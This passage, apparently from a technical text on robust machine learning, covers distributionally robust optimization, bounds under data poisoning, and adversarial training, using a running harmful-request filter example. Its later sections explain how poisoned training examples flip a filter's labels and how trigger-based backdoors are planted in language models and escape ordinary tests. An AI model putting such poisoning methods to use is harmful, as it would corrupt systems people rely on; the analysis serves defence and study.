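Protecting against the worst shift takes more data. In Zhou and Liu's bound for the χ² ball, the excess worst-case risk shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples. Halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). The bound is for the worst distribution in the ball, which may differ from the deployment distribution.

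### Error rates and surrogate losses

With 0-1 loss, the examples with the lowest loss are the ones the model gets right, and their loss is 0. The worst case over a total variation ball is therefore

the smaller of R_P + r and 1

Adding the same radius r to every model's error doesn't change their order, so DRO ranks models exactly as ERM does until r is so large that models tie at a worst-case error of 100%.

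For the request filter, the distance between the balanced training data and real traffic is 0.49. Across all shifts within that distance, the phrase filter has a worst-case error of 54%, and a filter that never flags anything has a worst-case error of 99%. DRO therefore selects the phrase filter, as ERM does, even though the phrase filter has an error of 7.94% in real traffic and the filter that never flags anything has an error of 1%. In this example, guarding against every shift of this size did not help with the shift that occurred.

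Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove the same for a wide family of divergences. With 0-1 loss, the model is either right or wrong on each example, so the worst distribution shifts weight from the examples it gets right to those it gets wrong. How much this raises the error depends only on the model's error on P.

Developers usually train with a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, because 0-1 loss is hard to optimize. DRO and ERM can then choose different models, as with the five losses above. But Hu and colleagues show that DRO may still not help. If the class contains every possible classifier and the developer knows P exactly, some solution of the DRO problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. The theorem assumes that the divergence is differentiable, which is true of KL but not total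 variation.

For a limited model class and a finite sample, a distributionally robust optimization solution for binary classification also solves an empirical risk minimization problem with a steeper loss. The steeper loss penalizes large errors more heavily, so outliers have more influence. The resulting classifier may be more robust in cross-entropy without being more robust in its error rate. In regression, squared loss is often the measure the developer cares about in both training and deployment, so the steeper loss may give real protection if the data contain few outliers.

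### Restricting what can change

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to how few restrictions the ambiguity set imposes. The weight of each example can change separately, so the worst distribution can put more weight on the examples the model gets wrong. They propose that the developer divide the training data into groups and let only the proportions of the groups change.

If the groups are the labels, the set contains only label shifts. For a moderate χ² ball, the worst risk is

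R_P + √δ × standard deviation of the group risks

where δ is the largest allowed average of (w − 1)². The filter's error rates on harmful and harmless requests are 2% and 8%, so their standard deviation over the balanced training data is 3 percentage points. A shift to 1% harmful requests needs a δ of 0.96, whose square root is 0.98. The worst risk is 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0794, which is the filter's actual error in traffic. By ruling out changes within each label, the developer has reduced the worst case from 54% to 7.94%.

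The radius limits the size of a shift but not its direction. This set therefore also contains a shift to 99% harmful requests, on which the filter that never flags is wrong 99% of the time. As a result, label-restricted DRO still selects the phrase filter. A developer who knows that harmful requests are rare should exclude such a shift from the set.

For covariate shift, the set should contain only shifts in the input distribution. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong developed a version of DRO for this case. Suppose two types of request are equally common, and a model is wrong on 10% of the first and 30% of the second because of noisy labels, so its overall error is 20%. If any shift within a total variation distance of 0.2 is possible, the worst error is 40%. If only the proportions of the two types can change, the second type rises to 70% at most, and the worst error is 24%. This is lower because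 the shift can no longer give extra weight to the individual requests whose noisy labels make the model wrong.

With enough data and a rich enough model class, guarding against covariate shift makes no difference. A model that makes the best prediction for every input has the lowest risk on every distribution of inputs, so ERM and DRO have the same target. As with importance weights, the choice between them matters when the class is too simple to fit the data well everywhere.

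Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, allows the test data to be any mixture of known groups, such as hospitals, languages or combinations of a label and a background. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest risk, and training minimizes the highest group risk. The earlier filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests in English and 14% in Polish, and its error is at most 14% on any mixture of labels and languages. If 80% of traffic is Polish and 1% is harmful, its error is 11.5%.

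This guarantee fails if the groups themselves change, for example because attackers reword their requests. Group DRO also has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because the training loss is close to 0 in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. The developer has to limit the fit with a penalty or by stopping training early, as with importance weights.

*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled deployment inputs to narrow the set of possible shifts. Its method keeps the distribution of those inputs fixed and allows p(y | x) to be any mixture of the versions found in the training groups. A numerical example with two groups varied the first group's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. The method's worst-case risk was stable and the lowest throughout.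 The risk for group DRO was also stable but higher, and the risk for ERM depended on the share. The comparison favours the new method because it measures the same worst-case risk that the method minimizes.

Cai, Jiang and Li (2024) argue in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* that such restrictions are needed to avoid overcautious decisions. In their example, someone sees a signal z and chooses a position x between −1 and 1. The cost is c × x, where c is z plus noise, and the aim is to keep a high percentile of the cost low. The best choice is 1 or −1 when z makes the sign of c clear, and 0 when it doesn't.

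For the 80th percentile, with z and the noise both having a standard deviation of 1, the best choice before any shift is 0 in 60% of cases. If the average of z rises from 0 to 2 and c depends on z as before, this falls to 12%, because z now usually makes it clear that c is positive. But a decision-maker who guards against every distribution in a ball just large enough to contain the new one chooses 0 in 95% of cases by Cai and colleagues' formula, or about 99.8% by their definition of the ball. This is because the ball also contains distributions in which the relation between z and c has changed, and under some of these a position of −1 would do badly.

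The example shows that unnecessary protection can substantially worsen performance, but this result depends almost entirely on the assumption of covariate shift. Under that assumption, the relation between z and c is unchanged, so the rule learned from the training data is already correct. If the relation has changed, that rule offers no protection. Cai and colleagues do not compare their method with DRO in experiments.

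### Bounds for the deployment distribution itself

A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions whose inputs have moved slightly, so one can treat adversarial training as a DRO problem. Most theory on Wasserstein DRO bounds either the risk on P or the worst risk in the ball. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the excess risk on a given deployment distribution Q.

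They compare ERM and DRO with robust satisficing, a newer method that needs no ball. The developer accepts a training loss up to ε above the lowest achievable one, and calls this level τ. The method then finds the model with the smallest k for which

R_Q ≤ τ + k × W for every distribution Q

where W is the Wasserstein distance from Q to the training sample. A larger ε gives up some performance on the training data in exchange for a smaller k, and hence for a risk that grows more slowly with the shift.

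Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit change in an example, and now let W be the distance between P and Q. The main terms of the three bounds are

ERM: L × W

DRO: L × max(W − r, 0) + penalty(r)

Robust satisficing: k × W + ε

DRO has one penalty for only the part of the shift outside the ball, and another equal to the most that the risk of h_P, the best model for P, can rise inside the ball. Increasing the radius lowers the first penalty until the ball reaches Q, while the second can only grow. The penalty for robust satisficing covers the whole shift, but at a rate k that is never more than L.

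Every bound also includes a sampling error, which shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, whereas an earlier bound for robust satisficing had a rate of n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. The other additional term is the lowest achievable risk on P minus the lowest achievable risk on Q. Excess risk already subtracts the lowest risk on Q, so that quantity cancels from both sides, and each inequality bounds R_Q itself by the lowest risk on P plus the other terms.

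The DRO bound also holds for h_P. Moving from P to the distribution in the ball nearest to Q raises the risk of h_P by at most the penalty, and moving the rest of the way to Q raises it by at most L × (W − r). With enough data to find h_P, ERM therefore has the same guarantee as DRO. Li and colleagues say that robust methods improve on ERM because the bounds for these methods have smaller shift terms, which doesn't follow for DRO. DRO may still do better in practice, but comparing these upper bounds can't establish that.

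Their example shows how the methods differ. A device multiplies a signal z by a gain x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. In training the signal is always 1, so ERM chooses a gain of 1, which gives zero training loss. If the signal in deployment is a, the loss is |a − 1|, which equals the Wasserstein distance between P and Q. Since L is 1, the ERM bound holds with equality, so no tighter bound using the same quantities is possible.

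DRO makes the same choice as ERM for every radius below 1. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 chooses a gain of 0.4 and has k = 0.4. With r = 0.5, the losses and their bounds are as follows.

| Deployment signal | Loss of ERM and DRO | Loss of robust satisficing | DRO bound | Robust satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
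| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.4 |

The DRO bound is never below the loss of ERM here, because the penalty cancels any reduction that the radius makes in the first term. Robust satisficing has a loss 0.6 higher than ERM when nothing changes, but a lower loss when the signal becomes much stronger.

If the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, Li and colleagues favour DRO with a radius equal to that size. The ball then contains Q, so the shift term disappears, while robust satisficing keeps a shift term and has about the same penalty. In the gain example, DRO loses 0.5 under a shift of 0.5 in either direction. Robust satisficing, with its tolerance set from the same information, gives a gain of 0.5 and loses 0.75 if the signal falls and 0.25 if it rises.

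If the developer knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size, robust satisficing has a smaller bound than DRO when the guessed size divided by the true size is at most 1 − k/L. Suppose the developer knows that the signal can only become stronger and guesses an increase of 0.6, which leads to k = 0.4. The guess then meets the condition if the true increase is at least 1. If the true increase is 2, the bound is 1.4 for robust satisficing and 2 for DRO.

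When the guess is correct or too high, the theory doesn't establish which bound is lower. In the gain example, a correct guess of 0.6 gives a bound of 0.6 for DRO and 0.84 for robust satisficing, but the actual losses are 0.6 and 0.36. The bounds describe worst cases, and a developer who knows the direction of a shift may care more about the likely case. In a stock-ordering problem with rising demand, Li and colleagues found that robust satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and the guess was far too low. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the guess was too high.

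In some deployments, many examples change slightly and a few change a lot. Kuhn and colleagues give the exact worst-case risk over the Lévy-Prokhorov ball, a set of distributions that allows both kinds of change. Their formula replaces each example's loss with the largest loss within a distance r of that example, then applies the total variation formula with the same r. If r is 0.2 and these larger losses are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 for the five examples, the worst-case risk is 0.60 instead of 0.48.

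### Comparisons with ERM

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, unrestricted DRO and DRO restricted to changes in label proportions on eight datasets, using linear models with a penalty tuned by cross-validation. On census data for predicting income, ERM had 15.3% error on ordinary test data and 30.4% on the worst allowed mix of labels. Unrestricted DRO did no better, with 15.4% and 30.4%. Label-restricted DRO had 18.7% error on ordinary data, 3.4 points higher than ERM, and 19.1% on the worst mix, 11.3 points lower.

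The other datasets showed a similar pattern. Unrestricted DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM on only two of the eight, and a higher one on five. Label-restricted DRO was better than ERM on seven. However, reducing the worst-case error can greatly increase the ordinary error. When the groups were subcategories of letter images, group-restricted DRO reduced the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% but raised the ordinary error from 17.5% to 34.2%. Hu and colleagues produced the shifts by reweighting test data within the same set and radius that they used for training, so the results measure what a developer gains by choosing the right set, not how often developers choose it.

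*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) reports more consistent gains in experiments with controlled shift probabilities. On the standard test set with squared loss, Wasserstein DRO reduced the loss from 1.088 to 0.973 (about 10%) when the shift probability was 0, and from 1.290 to 1.217 (about 5%) when it was 0.25. On a perturbed test set, the improvement was between 10% and 11% at nearly every shift probability.

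DRO's advantage here was at least as large without any shift as with it, whereas it should grow as the shift becomes more likely if DRO worked mainly by protecting against the shift. A plausible explanation is that DRO acted as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting noise in its training data. A fair comparison would therefore give ERM an equally well-tuned penalty.

The evidence from real shifts in tabular data is less favourable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites a finding that DRO methods with χ², KL and Wasserstein sets were ineffective on such data. The paper focuses on changes in p(y | x) and uses deployment data to adapt models to them. Hu and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason for the failure. A general ball spreads its protection over every possible change, whereas a change in people's behaviour or in a shop's prices affects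 particular relations between inputs and labels.

A better model can also help the groups that DRO aims to protect. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results for several methods on five tabular datasets without using the true group labels. Averaged over the datasets, a neural network trained by ERM had a mean score of 72.1 and a worst score of 44.7. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 72.9 and 46.0. TabICL, a model pretrained on other tables, reached 73.6 and 47.5 without any robust training.

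Mean and worst performance differed by 26 to 28 points for each of these methods, so there is clearly room for group-based training to improve the worst case. But the best method varied with the data. On the bank data, the neural network's worst score was 42.0 and XGBoost's was 33.9, although XGBoost had the better average over all five datasets. Beating one weak baseline on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a DRO method is worth the extra effort.

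### Choosing the radius

A developer has to choose the radius using knowledge of likely shifts, because the training sample alone contains no information about what will change after deployment.

1. Decide what may change. If only the proportions of labels or known groups can change, restrict the set to those proportions. Where the developer has no grounds for a restriction, a general ball is possible, but with 0-1 loss it will not change the ranking of models.
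2. Centre the set on the best estimate of Q. If unlabelled deployment data allow an estimate of the label proportions, use that estimate as the centre instead of the training proportions.
3. Measure past shifts. Split the available data by month, site or source, calculate how far the relevant proportions moved, and start with the largest movement over a period as long as the planned deployment. If the centre is an estimate, add its margin of error.
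4. Train models at several radii, including 0, and tune the penalty, learning rate and stopping time equally carefully at each.
5. Compare the models on a period or site that played no part in training or tuning. Unless some radius above 0 does better there, keep the ERM model.

Label and group proportions are easier to use in the third step than the total variation distance between whole input distributions, because samples alone give no useful upper bound on that distance.

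As the training set grows, only the part of the radius that covers sampling error should shrink. More training data reduces that error but doesn't make the deployment data more like the training data. Li and colleagues point out that most guarantees for DRO require the whole radius to shrink towards 0, because they apply to DRO used as protection against sampling error.

Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to adjust the radius, based on the ordinary risk and the variation in risk between groups. A developer can increase the radius as long as this reduces the variation without raising the ordinary risk too much. Cross-validation assesses this trade-off within the training data, so the developer still needs data from a later period or a different site to check that the groups capture the real shift.

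For the request filter, suppose black-box shift estimation puts the harmful share of traffic at 1%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. An approximate 95% upper limit is 2.6%, so the developer guards against harmful shares from 0 to 2.6%. The developer compares three filters, assigning a loss of 10 to each missed harmful request and 1 to each false alarm. Over this range, the worst average loss is 0.083 for the phrase filter, 0.26 for a filter that never flags, and 0.055 for a stricter filter that misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The developer should choose the stricter filter because its worst average loss is the lowest.

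A set centred on the balanced training data would lead to the wrong choice of filter here. The phrase filter's average loss on those data is 0.14, compared with 0.515 for the stricter filter, and its worst-case loss is also lower at every radius, so changing the radius would not correct the choice.

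## When an attacker has altered part of the training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the training examples but not the deployment data. P is then the training distribution after the attack, and Q is the benign distribution the developer meant to learn from.

Suppose the attacker replaces a random fraction η of the examples with examples from a distribution N of its choice. The training distribution becomes

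P = (1 − η) Q + η N

By the formula for contaminated data, TV(P, Q) is η × TV(N, Q), which is at most η. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) uses the same fact to show that all such mixtures lie inside a total variation ball. For a loss between 0 and 1, the model with the lowest risk on P therefore has an excess benign risk of at most 2η. If the attacker replaces one example in 1,000, the excess is at most 0.2 percentage points.

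Altering a share η of the examples changes any model's average training loss by at most η, so ERM's risk is still within 2η, plus sampling error, of the best model's. This holds even if the attacker sees the whole sample first. The attack may lead ERM to choose a very different model, but that model's average loss won't be much higher.

### Random and chosen replacements

When the attacker can't choose which examples to replace, a tighter bound holds. Since h_P has the lowest risk on the mixture,

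(1 − η) R_Q(h_P) + η R_N(h_P) ≤ (1 − η) R_Q(h_Q) + η R_N(h_Q)

and rearranging gives

R_Q(h_P) − R_Q(h_Q) ≤ η/(1 − η)

For η = 0.001 this is 0.001001, about half of 2η.

An attacker who chooses which examples to replace can also remove correct evidence. Suppose 190 of 100,000 training requests contain a certain phrase, all 190 are harmful, and the filter learns the majority label for the phrase. The attacker can replace 100 examples with requests that contain the phrase but are falsely labeled harmless. If the examples to be replaced are picked at random, nearly all of the 190 correct examples remain, and they outnumber the 100 false ones. If the attacker picks them, it can replace 100 of the 190, which leaves 90 correct examples and 100 false ones. The filter then learns the wrong label for the phrase and is wrong on 0.19% of requests.

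Learning theorists call the corruption malicious noise when the examples to be replaced are picked at random, and nasty noise when the attacker chooses them. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite limits on the error that deterministic prediction rules can guarantee at noise rate η. For all but very simple classes, the lowest such error is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise.

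ERM with 0-1 loss is often too slow to run exactly, so Blanc and colleagues also compare what fast algorithms can achieve. If an algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, letting the attacker choose which examples to replace, instead of picking them at random, adds only about η to the achievable error. If it only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are classes that a fast algorithm can learn when the replaced examples are picked at random, but no fast algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy when the attacker chooses which examples to replace, even if the share replaced is far smaller.

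Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that with a large enough sample, an attacker who sees the sample before altering it gains no advantage over one who must choose P in advance from the total variation ball. The developer collects many more examples than the algorithm needs and runs it on a random subset, so the attacker cannot tell which examples the algorithm will use. For an algorithm that needs n examples, their proof uses a sample of the order of n⁴.

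Some increase in the number of examples needed is unavoidable when the attacker can see the sample. One example is estimating how many values a uniform distribution can take when the attacker may delete examples. If there are m values, about √m examples are enough against an attacker who commits in advance, but about m are needed against one who sees the sample. The estimate relies on repeated values, and a sample of √m examples contains so few that an attacker who sees them can delete them.

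### Benign distributions that produce the same data

A better training method can't avoid these errors, because two different benign distributions can lead to the same poisoned data. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be benign distributions with TV(Q₁, Q₂) = η/(1 − η). If the truth is Q₁, the attacker adds examples where Q₂ has more probability, in proportion to the difference. If the truth is Q₂, it does the reverse. In both cases the training data have the density

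(1 − η) × max(q₁(z), q₂(z))

The added probability is (1 − η) × TV(Q₁, Q₂) = η, which is the attacker's share, so no learner can distinguish the two cases, however many examples it receives.

For example, suppose a phrase occurs in a share η/(1 − η) of unaltered requests, and the requests containing it are all harmful under Q₁ and all harmless under Q₂. After the attack, half of the training requests with the phrase are labeled harmful and half harmless. A deterministic rule is wrong on all requests with the phrase under one of the two distributions, so its error there is η/(1 − η), which matches the upper bound. A rule that guesses at random on these requests is wrong on half of them under either distribution, so randomized rules can beat the deterministic limit.

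If the attacker chooses which examples to replace, Q₁ and Q₂ can be 2η apart, because each is within η of their average. The same argument then gives a lower bound of 2η for deterministic rules.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) applies this argument to estimation. When estimating the mean of p-dimensional normal data from n examples, of which a fraction η are contaminated, the best squared error scales as the larger of p/n and η². With 10 dimensions and η = 0.001, the two terms are equal at about 10 million examples, ignoring constants. Beyond that, more data from the same poisoned source hardly reduces the error.

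Xu, Bello and Honorio (2020), in *A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications*, also express the attacker's budget as a total variation distance. Their lower bound adds a term δ for the attack, but they bound δ only from above, so δ may be 0. For mean estimation, their lower bound shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n grows, whatever the value of δ, so it does not account for the error that remains with unlimited data.

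### Attacks on a known input

A loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data needs only one wrong decision. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who know the test input and can alter up to a fraction η of the training examples to cause an error on it. The 2η limit does not apply here, because the attacker can prepare a different training set for each test input.

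Suppose ten phrases each occur in 190 of the 100,000 training requests, always in harmful ones, and the attacker can still alter 100 examples. In a single training set, the attacker can reverse the label of only one phrase, which makes the filter wrong on 0.19% of requests. If the attacker knows which phrase the next request will contain, it can reverse the label of that phrase. Every request with any of the ten phrases is then vulnerable, and the error is 1.9%.

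Hanneke and colleagues prove that when some model in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest achievable error under targeted attacks is of order dη, where d is the class's VC dimension and η is the fraction of the training data the attacker can alter. A deterministic learner can reach this rate. A class that can give ten phrases every possible combination of labels has a VC dimension of at least 10.

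Checking the labels would not stop every targeted attack. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that an attacker can make an error on a chosen input nearly certain by replacing about √m of m training examples with other correctly labelled ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the phrase example, an attacker could replace all 190 requests that contain the phrase with ordinary requests, leaving the filter no examples of the phrase to learn from. The theorem requires the learner to already have some chance, possibly small, of failing on the chosen input. It proves that suitable replacements exist, but finding them may be hard.

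### Noisy labels and randomized learners

Targeted attacks are more powerful when even the best model makes errors, because the evidence for the right answer can then be weak. Suppose a learner sees a million tosses of a fair coin and has to predict one more. The attacker knows how that toss will land and can change 1,000 of the million. If the learner predicts the majority, the attacker fails only when the correct side came up more than about 501,000 times. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so this happens about 2% of the time, and the learner's error rate rises from 50% to about 98%.

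Other deterministic rules have the same weakness. Each must switch its prediction from tails to heads at some point as the coin's bias toward heads increases, and near that point a few changes to the training data can produce either prediction.

A randomized learner can instead pick 1,000 of the million tosses at random and predict their majority. On average, the attacker has changed only one of them, while the number of heads among them has a standard deviation of about 16. The error is then about 52.5%. Using fewer tosses makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong side of a slightly biased coin, but that mistake raises the error only a little when the coin is nearly fair.

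Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that the best achievable excess error is of order √(ηd), up to logarithmic factors. A coin, for which d is 1, shows where the square root comes from. Without an attack, a good learner must usually predict heads when the probability of heads is 0.5 + √η, and tails when it is 0.5 − √η. Somewhere between the two, its chance of predicting heads must change by about √η over a step of 2η. The attacker can choose a coin at the middle of that step and shift its apparent probability of heads by η, away from the result of the test toss.

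With d coins, each supplies 1/d of the training data. An attacker who knows which coin will be tossed can target that coin alone and alter a share ηd of its tosses, so √η becomes √(ηd). In their proof, Chornomaz and colleagues draw the biases at random so that the other coins give no information about the target. They also show that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attack works at infinitely many sample sizes, so collecting more data does not solve the problem.

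For η = 0.001 and d = 10, the untargeted limit 2η is 0.002 and the targeted rate √(ηd) is 0.1, which is 50 times as large. But this targeted rate omits constants and logarithms. With them, the lower bound on the excess error is only 0.0028, and the upper bound is about 20, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when η is less than about 4 in 10 million. The theorem therefore shows how the error grows with η and d, but not that it is close to 10% here.

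For a finite class, their learner chooses each model with probability proportional to a weight, e^(−t × training error). A larger t makes accurate models more likely to be chosen, while a smaller t makes the choice more stable. Altering a share η of the examples changes each weight by at most a factor of e^(tη). With 1,000 models and η = 0.001, their formula sets t at about 83, so the attack can change a weight by at most 9%. They extend the method to infinite classes by first selecting a finite set of representative models.

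The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. It can calculate the probability of predicting heads, draw a number r between 0 and 1, and predict heads if r is below that probability. In the coin example, the attack moves the probability from about 0.5 to 0.475 or 0.525, so knowing r helps the attacker only when r falls between the original and altered probabilities. If the learner instead chose 1,000 tosses at random to use, it would have to keep that choice secret, because an attacker who knew it could change those tosses.

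### The lethal dose conjecture

The rates above describe whole classes of problems, but some inputs are easier to attack than others. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit for each input. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict the input's label reliably, any defence with N training examples can tolerate at most about N/n inserted or removed examples. If n is 500 and N is 100,000, the limit is of the order of 200.

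Wang and colleagues study three cases. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups to k labels. It needs about k clean examples, and altering about 1/k of the training data defeats any defence. In the hardest, each of m inputs has its own unrelated label, so the learner needs about m clean examples, and altering about 1/m of the data is enough to defeat any defence. These results cover only learners that treat the labels symmetrically, which excludes rules that ignore the data and always give the same answer.

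The third case has k classes with normally distributed inputs. Let Δ be the total variation distance between two such distributions whose centres are separated by the difference between the input's distances to its two nearest class centres. Wang and colleagues show that the learner needs at least about k/Δ clean examples, and that altering a share of about Δ/k of the training data is enough to defeat it. This fits the conjecture if k/Δ clean examples are also sufficient, which the stated result does not establish.

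With noisy labels, the conjecture is too strong as formally stated. A learner needs about 4,100 tosses to predict, with 90% reliability, the likelier side of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. For a million tosses, the conjecture therefore puts the limit at around 240 alterations, up to a constant factor. But heads lead by about 20,000 in a million tosses, so a majority vote tolerates nearly 20,000 insertions or removals. The ratio of this tolerance to the conjectured limit grows without bound as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant factor makes the conjecture true.

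The conjecture still helps explain defences that divide the data and vote. Deep Partition Aggregation uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of several parts, trains a model on each part, and predicts the majority answer. Suppose 100,000 examples are split into 200 parts of about 500, and 150 of the 200 models flag a request. Each insertion or removal affects only one model, so fewer than 50 such changes cannot alter the result. If the models can learn from fewer examples, the developer can use more parts and tolerate a larger attack. Wang and colleagues did this with better data augmentation, and roughly doubled the tolerated attack size on a set of everyday images and tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

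### Wasserstein DRO as a defence

Another defence is DRO with a ball centred on the poisoned sample, in the hope that the ball contains the benign distribution. Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, uses a Wasserstein ball with the radius

ρ = sampling error + η × W(N, Q)

where W(N, Q) is the distance between the attacker's examples and the benign ones. With high probability the ball then contains Q, so the worst risk in the ball is an upper limit on the benign risk. Instead of solving this problem exactly, Farokhi minimizes

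average training loss + ρ × L

where L is again the most that the loss can change per unit change in an example. For linear regression, L becomes a norm of the model's parameters, so the defence amounts to a familiar penalty on large parameters.

The guarantee requires that extreme examples be very rare, that L be finite over the region containing both benign and poisoned examples, and that the poisoned examples be independent draws from N. The developer also has to know an upper bound on η × W(N, Q). If η is 0.001 and no two examples can be more than 10 units apart, the attack adds at most 0.01 to the radius, but an attacker who can place examples 10,000 units away can add 10.

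The sampling error can be a bigger problem than the attack. With 100,000 examples and 20 dimensions, it is on the order of 100,000^(−1/20), or about 0.56 before constants, compared with 0.01 for the attack, so the guarantee may be true but too loose to use. The method is most relevant to regression with an unbounded loss, where the 2η limit doesn't hold. With a bounded loss, ERM already has that limit without any estimate of how far away the poisoned examples are.

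### Inputs that carry a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to behave normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a rare string of characters. Suppose 100 of 100,000 training requests are harmful and contain the string, but are labeled "harmless". A flexible filter can learn to pass requests with the string and treat all others as before. Its error on ordinary traffic stays at 7.94%, but it misses every harmful request that contains the string.

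This is consistent with the 2η limit, which covers only the benign distribution. Requests with the trigger form a separate deployment distribution. The event "the request contains the string" has probability 1 there, 0.001 in the poisoned training data and almost 0 in ordinary traffic. The total variation distance between the triggered requests and either of the other two distributions is therefore at least 0.999, so the bound allows any error. Held-out examples from the poisoned data don't expose the backdoor, because their false labels make it look correct.

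*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that ordinary tests did not reveal the attack. After later stages of training, the poisoned language models matched the capabilities of models trained on clean data, and they never produced the attacker's output on ordinary prompts in the main evaluation.

The share of poisoned data is also a poor measure of this risk. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. A few hundred poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. When the number of poisoned documents is fixed, adding clean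 data lowers both η and the limit on excess benign risk, but in these experiments the backdoor remained about as effective. Further training on clean data weakened a different backdoor, but slowly.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to learn the backdoor, but learned it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. They attribute this to ambiguity, since a model has no reason to connect the trigger with the unwanted behaviour if every training example contains both. Clean examples without the trigger show that the behaviour depends on it.

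Training separate models on different parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote can also protect inputs that contain triggers, because each poisoned example influences only one model. But if a few hundred poisoned documents were spread across different parts, a developer would need many hundreds of models to outvote the affected ones, which is impractical for large language models.

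## How adversarial training carries over to deployment data

An attacker who can't access the training data can still alter the inputs a model receives in deployment. Adversarial training prepares the model for this by minimizing the robust loss on examples from the training distribution P, but the attacker perturbs examples from the deployment distribution Q.

### The total variation bound for robust risk

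For a fixed model and a fixed set of allowed perturbations, the robust loss depends only on the example (x, y). The search for the worst perturbation takes place inside the function, which returns one number per example. If the ordinary loss lies between 0 and M, so does the robust loss. The proof of the total variation inequality needs nothing more, so with R^rob for robust risk,

|R^rob_Q − R^rob_P| ≤ M × TV(P, Q)

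The TV distance is between the unperturbed distributions, so it is the same as for ordinary risk. By the earlier argument for excess risk, the model with the lowest robust risk on P has excess robust risk of at most 2M × TV on Q.

Suppose attackers may misspell up to three words of a request. With the worst such misspelling of each request, the request filter misses 30% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones. Its robust error is then

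R^rob_P = 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.20

R^rob_Q = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.102

The robust error falls by 9.8 percentage points between training and deployment traffic, while the ordinary error rises by 2.94 points. Both changes are within the limit of 49 points. The robust error falls only because harmful requests are rarer in deployment. Attackers can still get 30% of harmful requests past the filter, so it is no safer than in training.

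The bound assumes that the allowed perturbations are the same in training and deployment. If attackers misspell ten words instead of three, the robust risk measured with three misspelled words gives little information about the deployment risk.

### Benign and perturbed inputs

A developer might instead treat the perturbed inputs as a separate deployment distribution and apply the ordinary bound. This usually fails, because tiny perturbations can make the total variation distance almost 1. Suppose the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker adds 0.01 to each. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.04 for a single number but 0.994 for the whole image, because many small differences together make the distributions easy to tell apart. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 if the distance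 between two images is defined as the largest difference between corresponding numbers.

The solution is to leave the perturbations in the loss and use total variation only for the natural shift. The risk on attacked deployment data can't exceed the robust risk on Q, so

risk on attacked data ≤ R^rob_Q ≤ R^rob_P + M × TV(P, Q)

If the robust error on P is 20% and the natural shift has a distance of 0.03, the error under attack on the deployment data is at most 23%.

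### Adversarial training as a Wasserstein problem

Adversarial training is also a form of DRO. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) describes the connection using Wasserstein distances of different orders. The order-1 distance used so far averages how far the probability mass moves, while the order-∞ distance is the furthest that any of the mass has to move. The paper sets the cost of changing a label to infinity, so only inputs can move.

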